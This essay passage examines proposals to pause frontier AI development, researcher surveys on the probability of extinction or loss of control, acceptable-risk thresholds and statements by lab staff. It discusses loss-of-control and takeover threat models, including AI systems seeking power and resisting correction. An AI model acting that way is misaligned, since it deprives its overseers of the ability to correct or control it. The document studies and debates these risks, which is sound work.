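Many opponents doubt that a halt could be enforced. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes an expert who thought that slowing companies and countries down could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. Inspectors can count missiles, but a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that runs permitted software. If only the most careful developers obeyed, the least careful would take the lead and might build the same dangerous system.

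This is a strong argument against stopping alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that binds everyone. Advanced training runs need many specialised chips, which are easier to track than software, and the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted governments to start developing verification methods because none yet existed. Trust may be a harder problem, because a government that sees a proposed pause as a trick to keep it behind will not accept inspections, however good the technology is. By September 2026, China was calling "Pacing the Frontier" a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

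Another objection is that a halt would hinder safety research. Researchers find faults in AI systems by testing them, and the most important faults may appear only in more capable systems. Supporters answer that today's models still have many unsolved problems to study, and that a halt could exempt small experiments under strict supervision. The exemption would have to be narrow, because a company could call almost any project safety research.

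In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics argued that attention to speculative catastrophes distracts from harms that AI is already causing. A pause on future models would do little about disinformation or the power of a few companies, because existing models would stay in use. AAAI's panel took this concern seriously but thought that dividing researchers into two camps would help neither. Of those who answered its question on the subject, 56% wanted people working on immediate and long-term dangers to coordinate better. A law could both limit new models and regulate existing ones, though legislators have limited time and may do only one.

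A pause could also protect the companies that are already ahead. If nobody may train a larger model, the firms with the largest models keep their lead, and smaller competitors lose their chance to catch up. Altman, whose company is one of the leaders, said that any coordinated slowdown must not feel like "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, or like collusion between the top laboratories. An independent regulator could reduce this danger by placing the heaviest obligations on the leaders. But the leaders have most of the technical knowledge that a regulator would need, so it would be hard to write the rules without their help.

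## Estimating the risk of extinction or loss of control

The argument for stopping AI development before a disaster is stronger if the disaster is likely. AI Impacts has asked researchers how likely such a disaster is in all four of its surveys, and the median answer has never been below 5%. Some survey answers are strange, however. In two surveys, researchers who were asked about one particular kind of AI catastrophe gave it a higher probability than other researchers gave to AI catastrophes of all kinds combined. In the University College London survey, very few respondents named extinction as their main worry.

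### What AI Impacts asked

For the HLMI question, all respondents were asked to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. AI Impacts gave human extinction as an example of the worst outcome, "extremely bad". *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) reports that respondents in 2022 gave, on average, 50% to the two good outcomes, 18% to a neutral one and 31% to the two bad ones, including 14% to "extremely bad". Few respondents' answers matched these averages. A quarter gave "extremely bad" no chance, while 9% gave it at least 50%, up from 3% in 2016.

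"Extremely bad" is vague, because extinction is only an example. One respondent might include a worldwide dictatorship, and another a long economic depression. AI Impacts therefore added two questions in 2022, and a third in 2023, about a more exact outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version is about the chance that "future AI advances" will cause this outcome. The control version is about the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause it. The 100-year version is the general version with the outcome limited to the next 100 years.

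Each respondent saw only one version, chosen at random, near the end of the questionnaire. In 2023 about half got the general version and a quarter got each of the others. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that 95% of respondents that year answered one of the three, so people who gave up or skipped the question can't have changed the results much. In 2022, when there were two versions, only 311 of the 738 respondents answered one. Because the versions were assigned at random, any gap between the groups' answers should come from the wording or from chance. But since each respondent saw only one version, nobody can check whether a particular person would have answered two consistently.

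Even the more exact wording covers very different futures. "Disempowerment" might include a world in which people live comfortably while AI systems make every important decision. Grace guessed in 2023 that most of the probability on "extremely bad" outcomes referred to disasters on the scale of extinction, because the new questions had produced similar medians. In the FAQ she is more cautious about extinction itself. Some respondents wrote comments about other disasters, which AI Impacts treats as some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the total. A headline about a "5% chance of human extinction" therefore overstates what respondents said.

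### The estimates

The table combines figures from Grace and colleagues, AI Impacts and Portfolio. The 16.2% comes from the study of a Harvard audience. A dash means the figure is missing.

| Question | Survey | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI | 2016 | – | 5% | – | – |
| "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
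| "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General version | 2022 | 149 | 5% | – | – |
| General version | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| General version | 2024 | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| Control version | 2022 | 162 | 10% | – | – |
| Control version | 2023 | 661 | 10% | – | 51% |
| 100-year version | 2023 | 655 | 5% | – | 41% |
| All three versions together | 2024 | 1,489 | – | 18.2% | 51% |

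The two 51% figures in the table measure different things. In 2023, 51% of those who saw the control version gave at least 10%. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 51% did so across all three versions. The 2023 figure across all three versions was about 47%, so the like-for-like increase was around 4 points, and chance alone could produce an increase of about 3. Researchers had probably become slightly more pessimistic by the end of 2024. That year, 26% of respondents gave at least 25%.

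The share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, more than chance would explain. ChatGPT and the letter calling for a six-month pause both came out between the two surveys and might have been expected to increase pessimism.

In 2023 respondents also gave lower figures for "extremely bad" outcomes than for extinction or disempowerment, even though "extremely bad" is the broader category. The mean was 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes on the HLMI question and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment on the general version. Nearly everyone who answered the general version had answered the HLMI question a few minutes earlier. One possible reason for the difference is that the HLMI question made respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, and they kept some for each of the other four. Some respondents may also have feared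 a catastrophe from AI less capable than HLMI.

Zhang and colleagues used the same five outcomes in their 2019 survey and found a median of 2% for "extremely bad", according to Grace and colleagues. This is lower than the medians from 2016 and 2022, but the figures are not directly comparable because Zhang and colleagues had changed the definition of HLMI, so their respondents were asked about a different kind of machine.

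### A narrower risk with a higher estimate

In 2022 the median answer was 10% for the control version and 5% for the general version. Any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is also caused by advances in AI, so a consistent respondent cannot give the control version a higher probability. The probability should normally be lower, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe.

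Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, suggested that the medians differed because different people answered the two versions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a few responses could move the median from one to the other. On the HLMI question that year, 48% of respondents gave at least 10%. If 48% of all researchers would also have given at least 10% on the control version, a random group of 162 would have had a median of 10% more than a quarter of the time. Chance could therefore explain the 2022 result without any psychological effect.

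But the same thing happened in 2023 with much larger groups, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. The median was again 10% for the control version and 5% for the general version. Rounding exaggerated the difference, since 51% of the control group and 47% of the general group answered at least 10%, and chance could produce a gap of nearly 5 points. However, if the true share for the control version had also been 47%, a group of 661 would have had a median of 10% only about one time in 16. That median would have been even less likely if the true share had been lower than for the general version, as logic suggests.

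Respondents may also have found the control version easier to picture. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. "Future AI advances" doesn't bring any particular disaster to mind, whereas an AI that nobody can control is familiar from films and news reports. The answers to the 100-year version fit this explanation. It is also narrower than the general version, but adding a deadline doesn't make the disaster easier to picture. The share of respondents giving at least 10% was 41%, against 47% for the general version, which is consistent with the rule that a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it.

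The difference may have a more ordinary explanation. Respondents may think that nearly every AI catastrophe would involve a loss of control, in which case the two versions should get nearly the same answers and chance would only have to explain a small gap. Or some respondents may have misread the control version as asking how likely a catastrophe is if people cannot control advanced AI. That reading would produce higher figures even from people whose answers were consistent. AI Impacts could test this by asking each person for the total risk and then for the part of it that comes from loss of control.

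The anomaly also weakens an argument that Grace makes in the FAQ. She reasons that the narrower versions set a minimum for the general risk, since anyone who gives a 5% probability of catastrophe within 100 years must give at least 5% for all time. This is true of consistent people, but the answers to the control version show that groups of researchers do not always answer consistently. Her main claim still holds, because the median for the general version alone was 5%.

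### Beliefs about control

Answers to other questions from 2023 help explain why researchers might put the risk from uncontrolled AI at 5% or 10%, rather than near zero or near certainty. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of these respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. They generally did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems, perhaps because they expected the danger much later.

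Respondents also estimated the chance that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median estimate was at least 50% for ten of them. The exception was taking "actions to attain power", which is central to the argument that an advanced AI would resist correction. A researcher can therefore accept Russell's problem and still doubt that it would end in disaster.

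A moderate-looking estimate can come from combining several doubts. Suppose a researcher gives a 40% chance that powerful AI will seek power, a 40% chance that people will then fail to stop it, and a 40% chance that the damage will be permanent. These multiply to about 6%, even though she finds no single step far-fetched. The published answers do not show how many respondents reasoned this way.

Sixty-one percent of the researchers surveyed thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices. Not knowing those reasons makes it harder to notice that a system has the wrong goal. But a system can be hard to understand and still be easy to switch off, so this result alone is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

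### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports answers to an open question, not probability estimates. In the summer of 2024, the team invited authors of AI preprints to answer "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 did. The team assigned each answer to up to three topics. Only 3.4% of answers concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for the effect on jobs. Hype and the public's poor understanding of AI each came up in about 5% of answers.

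The 3.4% depends partly on how the team divided answers into topics. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Since one answer could count under several topics, the share that mentioned at least one of these five is between 4% and 12%. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, accepts that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" (Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Merging categories would also raise the figures for other worries. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

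These results are compatible with AI Impacts' estimates, since a question about respondents' greatest worry would miss a fear of extinction that came second. AI Impacts' method has the opposite weakness. Even a respondent who has never worried about extinction has to give a number, and an answer of "5%" looks the same whether she has feared it for years or has only just thought of it. In 2023 only about 10% of AI Impacts' respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so probably not many more than that would name the subject unprompted as their greatest worry.

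Researchers can be optimistic about AI overall and still give a high estimate of the risk. In the University College London survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance. These estimates don't show whether respondents considered such a chance acceptable.

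Researchers can put the risk at 5% and still think that other people worry about it for the wrong reasons. In the same survey, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. They might mean that the public expects a robot uprising next year or believes companies' exaggerated claims.

Karanam answers her title's question with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, since the survey shows only that few researchers are *mainly* concerned about the existential threat. By the same logic, most researchers would be unconcerned about misinformation, because over 90% named something else as their main concern.

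### How bad a catastrophe has to be

"Catastrophe" can mean anything from an expensive accident to the end of humanity, so estimates from different surveys may describe very different events. In their language-technology survey, Michael and colleagues set the threshold at a disaster "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Such a war might leave survivors who could rebuild, so this threshold is somewhat lower than extinction or permanent disempowerment.

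Only 36% of the language researchers found such a catastrophe plausible, although the lower bar should have made agreement easier. In the same year, 48% of AI Impacts' respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. The other conditions in the statement may explain the lower figure. The catastrophe had to happen this century and result from "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems", which seems to exclude one caused by a person who uses AI to build a weapon. AI Impacts had told its respondents to assume that HLMI would exist and to think about the long run. The two surveys also reached different researchers, and some people may not call an event plausible unless they think its chance is well over 10%.

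A 2022 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues used a stricter definition, covering only human extinction from AI by 2100. Its AI experts gave a median estimate of 3%, according to Grace and colleagues. The stricter definition could explain why this is lower than AI Impacts' 5%, which also covered outcomes where people survived but lost all power. But the margin of error ran from about 0.5% to 10%, so the study does not show how much difference the definition made.

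At the other extreme, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 risks. It was a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds, usually seeing a summary of the group's answers in between. The experts judged that, under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of producing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. This is less alarming than it seems beside the AI Impacts results, because a catastrophe could mean financial losses of over $100 billion rather than over a million deaths.

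An expert could, without contradiction, expect a catastrophe within five years and put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand, because a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 without threatening human survival, and a few large cyberattacks could cause a loss of that size across the world economy over five years. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely by 2030. The risks are certainly not independent, since a single attack could belong under several headings, but the calculation shows how common such an event might be.

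The Delphi panel's answers are more useful than AI Impacts' for comparing policies. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would adopt practical safety measures, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. AI Impacts' extinction questions don't specify what safety measures to assume, so two people with identical views of the technology could answer 2% and 20% if one expects strict regulation and the other expects none.

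### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to having to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer based on that assumption could support an alarming conclusion.

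He is right about the HLMI question, which asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. Someone who thinks HLMI is impossible can give "extremely bad" 20% without expecting any disaster, and a careless journalist could report her as a pessimist. But the assumption does not explain AI Impacts' high figures. None of the three extinction versions includes it, and in 2023 between 41% and 51% of respondents to those versions gave the outcome at least a 10% chance, compared with 38% on the HLMI question.

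Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions involved "baseless speculation" about extinction without any mechanism, and did not make clear what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist. He also feared that such vague ideas distracted from more urgent problems.

A question about total risk has to leave the mechanism open, because naming one would exclude the others. Still, van Erven's point about expertise is strong. A machine-learning researcher knows much more about whether a training method is likely to produce a certain fault than about how governments would react to a crisis. With no mechanism to examine, she has to rely mostly on the second kind of judgement. More detail would not necessarily have lowered the estimates. The version about loss of control came closest to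 naming a mechanism, and it had the highest share of respondents who gave an estimate of 10% or more.

Grace replied in Scientific American that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should measure this. According to the FAQ, even rough guesses are enough to disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which would reassure the public if it were true. Grace adds that governments have to act on some guess about the future, whether they rush a technology or regulate it carefully.

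O'Donovan's team has a different complaint, that asking experts for predictions hides their uncertainty and the variety of their views. This is a fair criticism of headlines that quote one median, but less fair of the survey itself, because AI Impacts also published the spread of individual answers, which ran from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism. The spread does not show each person's reasoning or how confident they were in their number.

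Dietterich doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and they did not have to justify their figures. AI Impacts does not really claim otherwise. In the introduction to its 2022 questionnaire, it told people to give their "current best guesses", and the survey took about 15 minutes. Dietterich wants funding for research that assesses each risk and benefit in detail. Grace also thinks more thorough analysis would often be a better response to the survey than acting on its exact numbers, but she sees no reason to keep the guesses private until someone has done that analysis.

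## Going on despite the risk

Many researchers who see a real chance of an AI catastrophe keep working in AI. Observers often conclude that these researchers accept the risk, reasoning that people who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 10% would stop if they thought the risk wasn't worth taking.

Other people draw the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour. They reason that if the experts haven't resigned, the danger can't be as large as those experts say in surveys. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on LessWrong in May 2026, warns that the public may be making unwarranted inferences of this kind. Both conclusions treat staying in a job as a judgement on the whole future of AI, but researchers usually decide whether to resign based on what their own departure would change.

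### Why working is not the same as accepting

The estimate itself may be hasty. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that most machine-learning researchers have anything like a probability of AI catastrophe in mind, and thought they supply a number because a survey asks for one. If so, a respondent who typed "5%" never weighed that risk against her work, and her staying in the field doesn't show whether she finds it acceptable.

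AI Impacts points out that its four versions of the question got similar answers, which makes it unlikely that the numbers are arbitrary. But someone who has just written "5%" on one version will probably write it again on the next, and can do so without ever having acted on that estimate. It is also unclear whether more thought would lower the estimates. In 2023 only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability, which could be because thinking about the subject worries people or because worried people think about it more.

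Most respondents don't build frontier AI either. Two-thirds of Field's respondents were academics, and "industry" includes many firms that will never train a frontier model. A professor who develops software that reads X-rays can consider the race between the big companies reckless and see no reason to stop her own work. She may contribute to that race indirectly, by publishing methods or training students the companies hire, but her job is poor evidence that she approves of it.

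A researcher who works on frontier models may think leaving would change nothing. If her employer could replace her within a month, the risk is 10% whether she stays or goes, and her decision mainly affects her own career. This argument is weaker for the few people whose skills are hard to replace. It also has a well-known flaw when many people rely on it, because a thousand researchers who each consider themselves replaceable may together be essential.

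Others stay because they think their presence lowers the risk. Someone who looks for dangerous faults in new models might reasonably believe the world would be less safe if she left, and the higher her estimate of the risk, the stronger her reason to stay. Neither she nor outsiders can easily tell whether she is right, and her salary gives her a reason to hope she is.

Finally, a researcher may want everyone to stop but refuse to stop alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He had also signed "Pacing the Frontier". Since he publicly asks governments and companies to reduce the risk, it would be odd to say he accepts it.

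Some researchers surely do accept the risk. The LessWrong proposal mentions an essay by Daniel Eth on why people who fear extinction don't quit. One reason he gives is that they may think the benefits of AGI outweigh the danger. The inference is right about people who think this, but nobody knows how many there are.

### The nearest survey evidence

No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers what chance of catastrophe they would accept, or whether they would continue developing AI at a stated level of risk. The closest results come from questions on other topics.

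In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. The share was 58% among all respondents, which implies about 79% among those who weren't optimists. Of the respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

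The optimists may still think the gamble is not worth taking, because the risk of a bad outcome can be too great even when a good outcome is more likely. The question also took the arrival of HLMI as given, so respondents could answer optimistically and still think that people should not build it.

The University College London result comes a little closer, because respondents compared AI's benefits with its risks, and 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks. However, they were judging AI in general, including translation software and medical imaging, and the 87% includes people who thought the benefits and risks were equal. A respondent could give this answer and still oppose the next generation of frontier models.

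Field's survey suggests that many people who want to press ahead do so because they think the risk is low. Respondents who wanted AGI sooner tended to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated" and that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that these risks are overstated averaged 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among AI safety researchers. The sample had very few people from industry or safety research, and beliefs about risk may influence preferred timing or the reverse. Still, the results fit the idea that researchers disagree more about how large the risk is than about how much risk they would tolerate. Despite their differences, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

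*Quick polls on AGI doom* did ask the missing question, though of Effective Altruism Forum readers rather than AI researchers: "At what P(doom) is it unacceptable to develop AGI?" P(doom) is shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The median answer was 1%, but only five to seven people responded, so one or two more could have changed it a lot.

The poll is more useful for showing how much an answer depends on what the respondent means by "doom". Of the 21 people who defined the term, about 80% did not include a bloodless loss of human control, whereas AI Impacts' questions count permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe. One participant who did include it gave 80% as his maximum acceptable P(doom). He expected that an AI in control would probably treat people well and help them end poverty and ageing, so he thought most of the outcomes he counted as doom were not very bad. He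 also wanted developers to pause once they reached AGI. A survey that asked researchers only for a maximum acceptable P(doom) would make him look reckless, although his plan was more cautious than that of many people who gave a lower number.

### Thresholds from economics and the first atomic test

Economic models can produce almost any threshold for acceptable risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much of people's consumption a benevolent planner, who weighs the welfare of present and future people, would give up to remove the risk of extinction. If the risk starts near zero but keeps growing, the planner would give up almost all consumption. If the risk stays so small that it seems negligible, the planner would still give up a substantial share, especially if the planner is patient. Faster growth from AI makes the planner more cautious, because extinction would then destroy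 a richer future.

At the other extreme, a participant in the forum discussion cited a paper in which economic growth could justify a 33% chance of doom. Such results depend heavily on how much the model assumes extra wealth improves the lives of people who are already comfortable. The larger the assumed improvement, the more risk is worth taking, because people who would be only slightly happier with ten times their income have little reason to risk their lives for it.

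In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and kill everyone. Arthur Compton was one of the scientific leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him and reported in a 1959 article that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been greater than about three in a million. The 5% that AI Impacts' respondents typically give is nearly 17,000 times as high.

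The two numbers are less comparable than they look. Buck's account is second-hand and appeared 14 years after the test. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, denied that they had knowingly accepted a small probability of ignition, because he thought their calculations had shown it was impossible. Those calculations used known physics, but nobody has equations for how an unbuilt AI will behave or how governments will respond, so an AI researcher's 5% largely reflects her uncertainty. By Compton's standard, though, that uncertainty would be a reason to stop and investigate, and no current method could show that the risk from superintelligence is below three in a million.

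Compton's attitude to the race also differs from the one many AI researchers describe. In his 1956 memoir, he recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity, so he was apparently prepared to stop even if Germany did not. By contrast, Axios reports that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project in warning that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

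### One estimate, two policies

To decide whether to go ahead, a researcher has to know what would happen if development waited, even if she has already estimated the risk carefully.

Suppose a good outcome is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. If the risk of catastrophe is *p*, going ahead now is worth 1 − *p*. Delay reduces the value of a good outcome by a fraction *c* and changes the risk to *q*, so delaying is worth (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*).

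Suppose a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0. With a 10% risk, going ahead is worth 0.900. Suppose also that delay reduces the value of a good outcome by 3%. If delay lowers the risk to 8%, waiting is worth 0.97 × 0.92, or 0.892, so going ahead is slightly better. If delay lowers the risk to 5%, waiting is worth 0.97 × 0.95, or 0.922, so waiting is better. Two researchers who both answer "10%" in a survey can therefore have the same tolerance for risk and still support opposite policies, only because they disagree about how much safer delay would make AI.

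The two options are equally good when *q* = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). The table shows this break-even point for different estimates when the loss from delay is 3%.

| Risk of going ahead now | Delay is better if the later risk is below | Share of the risk that delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Never better | – |
| 5% | 2.1% | 59% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 28% |
| 25% | 22.7% | 9% |

A researcher who gives the typical 5% would thus have to believe that waiting removes more than half of the danger, while one who gives 25% would only have to believe that it reduces the danger modestly. Higher estimates make delay more attractive, but they don't settle the matter on their own. For someone who thinks that delay has almost no downside, even a 1% risk could justify a long one.

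How much harm a delay would do depends on whose interests count. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If advanced AI would end death from disease and old age, and only people alive today matter, a four-year delay would mean losing about 3% of them. If all future generations matter equally, four years matter very little compared with the centuries that extinction would take away. The harm would then come mainly from the chance that a pause might become permanent or that another disaster might strike first. *Quick polls on AGI doom* suggested both possibilities to its respondents, among other considerations.

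The argument for expecting a lower risk later is that "Safety progress takes time," as *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* puts it. The essay expresses hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment work, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but argues that even these systems would need enough time at each stage before developers move on to the next. However, if opponents of a halt are right that safety research needs more capable models, *q* may be hardly lower than *p*. It could even be higher if only the careful developers waited.

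The same calculation explains why someone might want all companies to stop together but not want one to stop alone. If one company stops and its rivals continue, the risk may stay at 10%, and delay is worth 0.97 × 0.90, or 0.873, which is worse than going ahead. If all of them stop and use the time well, the risk might fall to 5%, and delay becomes the better choice. Staff at that company could therefore consistently keep building models while signing a petition for a worldwide slowdown.

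Some people reject this way of deciding. One commenter on the forum poll argued that asking for an acceptable P(doom) was like asking what percentage of the world's population one is willing to kill in expectation. Even a 0.01% chance of extinction amounts to roughly a million expected deaths, and in his view no hoped-for benefit could entitle anyone to impose that on everybody else. Someone replied that billions of people will die in the coming decades without AGI, some of them from causes it could prevent, and that AGI might also avert an engineered pandemic. They then asked whether the gamble would become acceptable if the United Nations voted for it. That question addresses the strongest part of the objection, the lack of consent. A surgeon needs the patient's consent to perform risky surgery, even when its expected value is favourable enough to give the patient a good reason to choose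 it.

### What people at the laboratories say

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In a public post, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

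Coxon also tried to explain why his former colleagues continue, and his explanation differs by company. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". They have not accepted the risk, because they have not fully faced it. At Anthropic, he thought people understood the stakes but felt locked in a race: "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". These colleagues do go on despite the risk, but they are comparing Anthropic with a less careful company rather than with a world where nobody builds superintelligence.

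This is one man's account of other people's motives, written as he left in protest. It would be useful to know how many of his colleagues think it describes them. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he also claimed that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press and express more fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate how worried they are, and anonymous surveys are a better guide.

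Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He considered the risk from present models low, but worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, each perhaps faster than the last.

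Hubinger puts the risk at 10% and keeps his job, which is to find out how alignment can fail. Someone worried about this danger has good reason to do that work, so his staying does not show that he accepts the risk. In his post, he does not say what level of risk he would tolerate. He and Coxon agree that AI could kill everyone and that nobody knows how to prevent it. They disagree about their employer, which Coxon called irresponsible and Hubinger believed was "trying its best".

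Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, supported the warning two days after the resignation. He saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Like Coxon, he described a danger but did not say how much of it would be tolerable.

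An Anthropic employee who works on making the company's models more powerful said in an online discussion that he does this work because he thinks it lowers existential risk overall. He put the chance that he is making a horrible and immensely harmful mistake at around 25%. He also thought that the same work at other AI companies was probably quite bad for the world.

His 25% is the chance that his own contribution does harm, not a risk estimate of the kind that AI Impacts collects. It could be the same whether he thought extinction 2% or 60% likely. He is also weighing that harm against a reduction in risk, not against money or scientific progress. But the odds alone do not justify his choice, because a 75% chance of helping and a 25% chance of harming are worthwhile on average only if the harm would be less than three times as large as the help, and "immensely harmful" might well mean more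 than that.

Critics of the laboratories explain this more harshly, saying that clever, well-paid people can persuade themselves that almost any job is good for the world. They add that AI researchers, unlike most employees of dangerous industries, have usually heard the arguments against their work, often from their own chief executives. This is a fair reason to distrust researchers' claim that taking part lowers the risk, but it doesn't show that they are insincere. Researchers who sincerely believe they are lowering the risk haven't agreed to bear it, even if they are mistaken.

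### A pledge to stop together

The LessWrong proposal of May 2026 tries to distinguish researchers who accept the risk from those who only feel powerless. Its central idea is a pledge by each researcher to stop working on AI capabilities for at least a certain number of months, which would take effect only if enough colleagues across all the frontier companies made the same pledge.

The project would begin with a survey asking researchers under what conditions they would act on their concerns. If the answers were encouraging, a website would collect pledges and publish the total for each company without naming it. Pledgers could then see how close they were to the required number and prepare. When the time came, they could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research. The draft list of companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI,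 xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

One model was the moratorium on mirror life, synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Biologists who had pioneered the research agreed to stop because they could not rule out a catastrophe. The precedent is encouraging but not very close, because far fewer people worked on mirror life and no industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars was waiting for the results.

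The condition removes the fear of stopping alone, but employers could still dismiss people who walked out, and foreign staff in the United States on H-1B visas would then have only 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China might also attract the government's attention. The organisers would have to confirm that each pledger really worked at a frontier company without creating a list of names that could leak, and according to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to check a work email address.

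The effect of a walkout is also uncertain. One commenter feared that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. He estimated that the companies he trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need help from staff at xAI. The proposer accepted that second-tier companies were close behind and that the time when researchers could have a major effect might be ending, but thought companies still needed their researchers for now.

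Even if the pledge remained incomplete, thousands of signatures would make it hard to maintain that people at the frontier companies keep working because they find the risk acceptable. A low total would be more ambiguous. The proposal suggests that it would strengthen the case for government action by showing that researchers are reluctant to act themselves, but it could also mean that they consider the risk worth taking, doubt that a walkout would work, or can't risk losing a visa. Signatures might also overstate commitment, since it is easy to sign a pledge that you expect will never take effect.

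A survey could separate these explanations. *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, another set of questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes a global pause from one by a single country, and includes separate questions on whether it is acceptable to work on capabilities at a safer or a less safe company. Asking researchers at frontier companies such questions, with a stated risk of 1%, 5% or 10% in each version, would directly measure how much risk they accept. Each person would need to answer twice, once assuming that every other company stops and once assuming that none does.

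## Willingness to do dual-use research

Many AI researchers have to decide whether to join a project whose results could do harm, though few will ever have to decide whether to stop working on AI altogether. A vision system that finds flood survivors from the air can also find targets for a drone, and research meant to make AI safer may also make it more capable.

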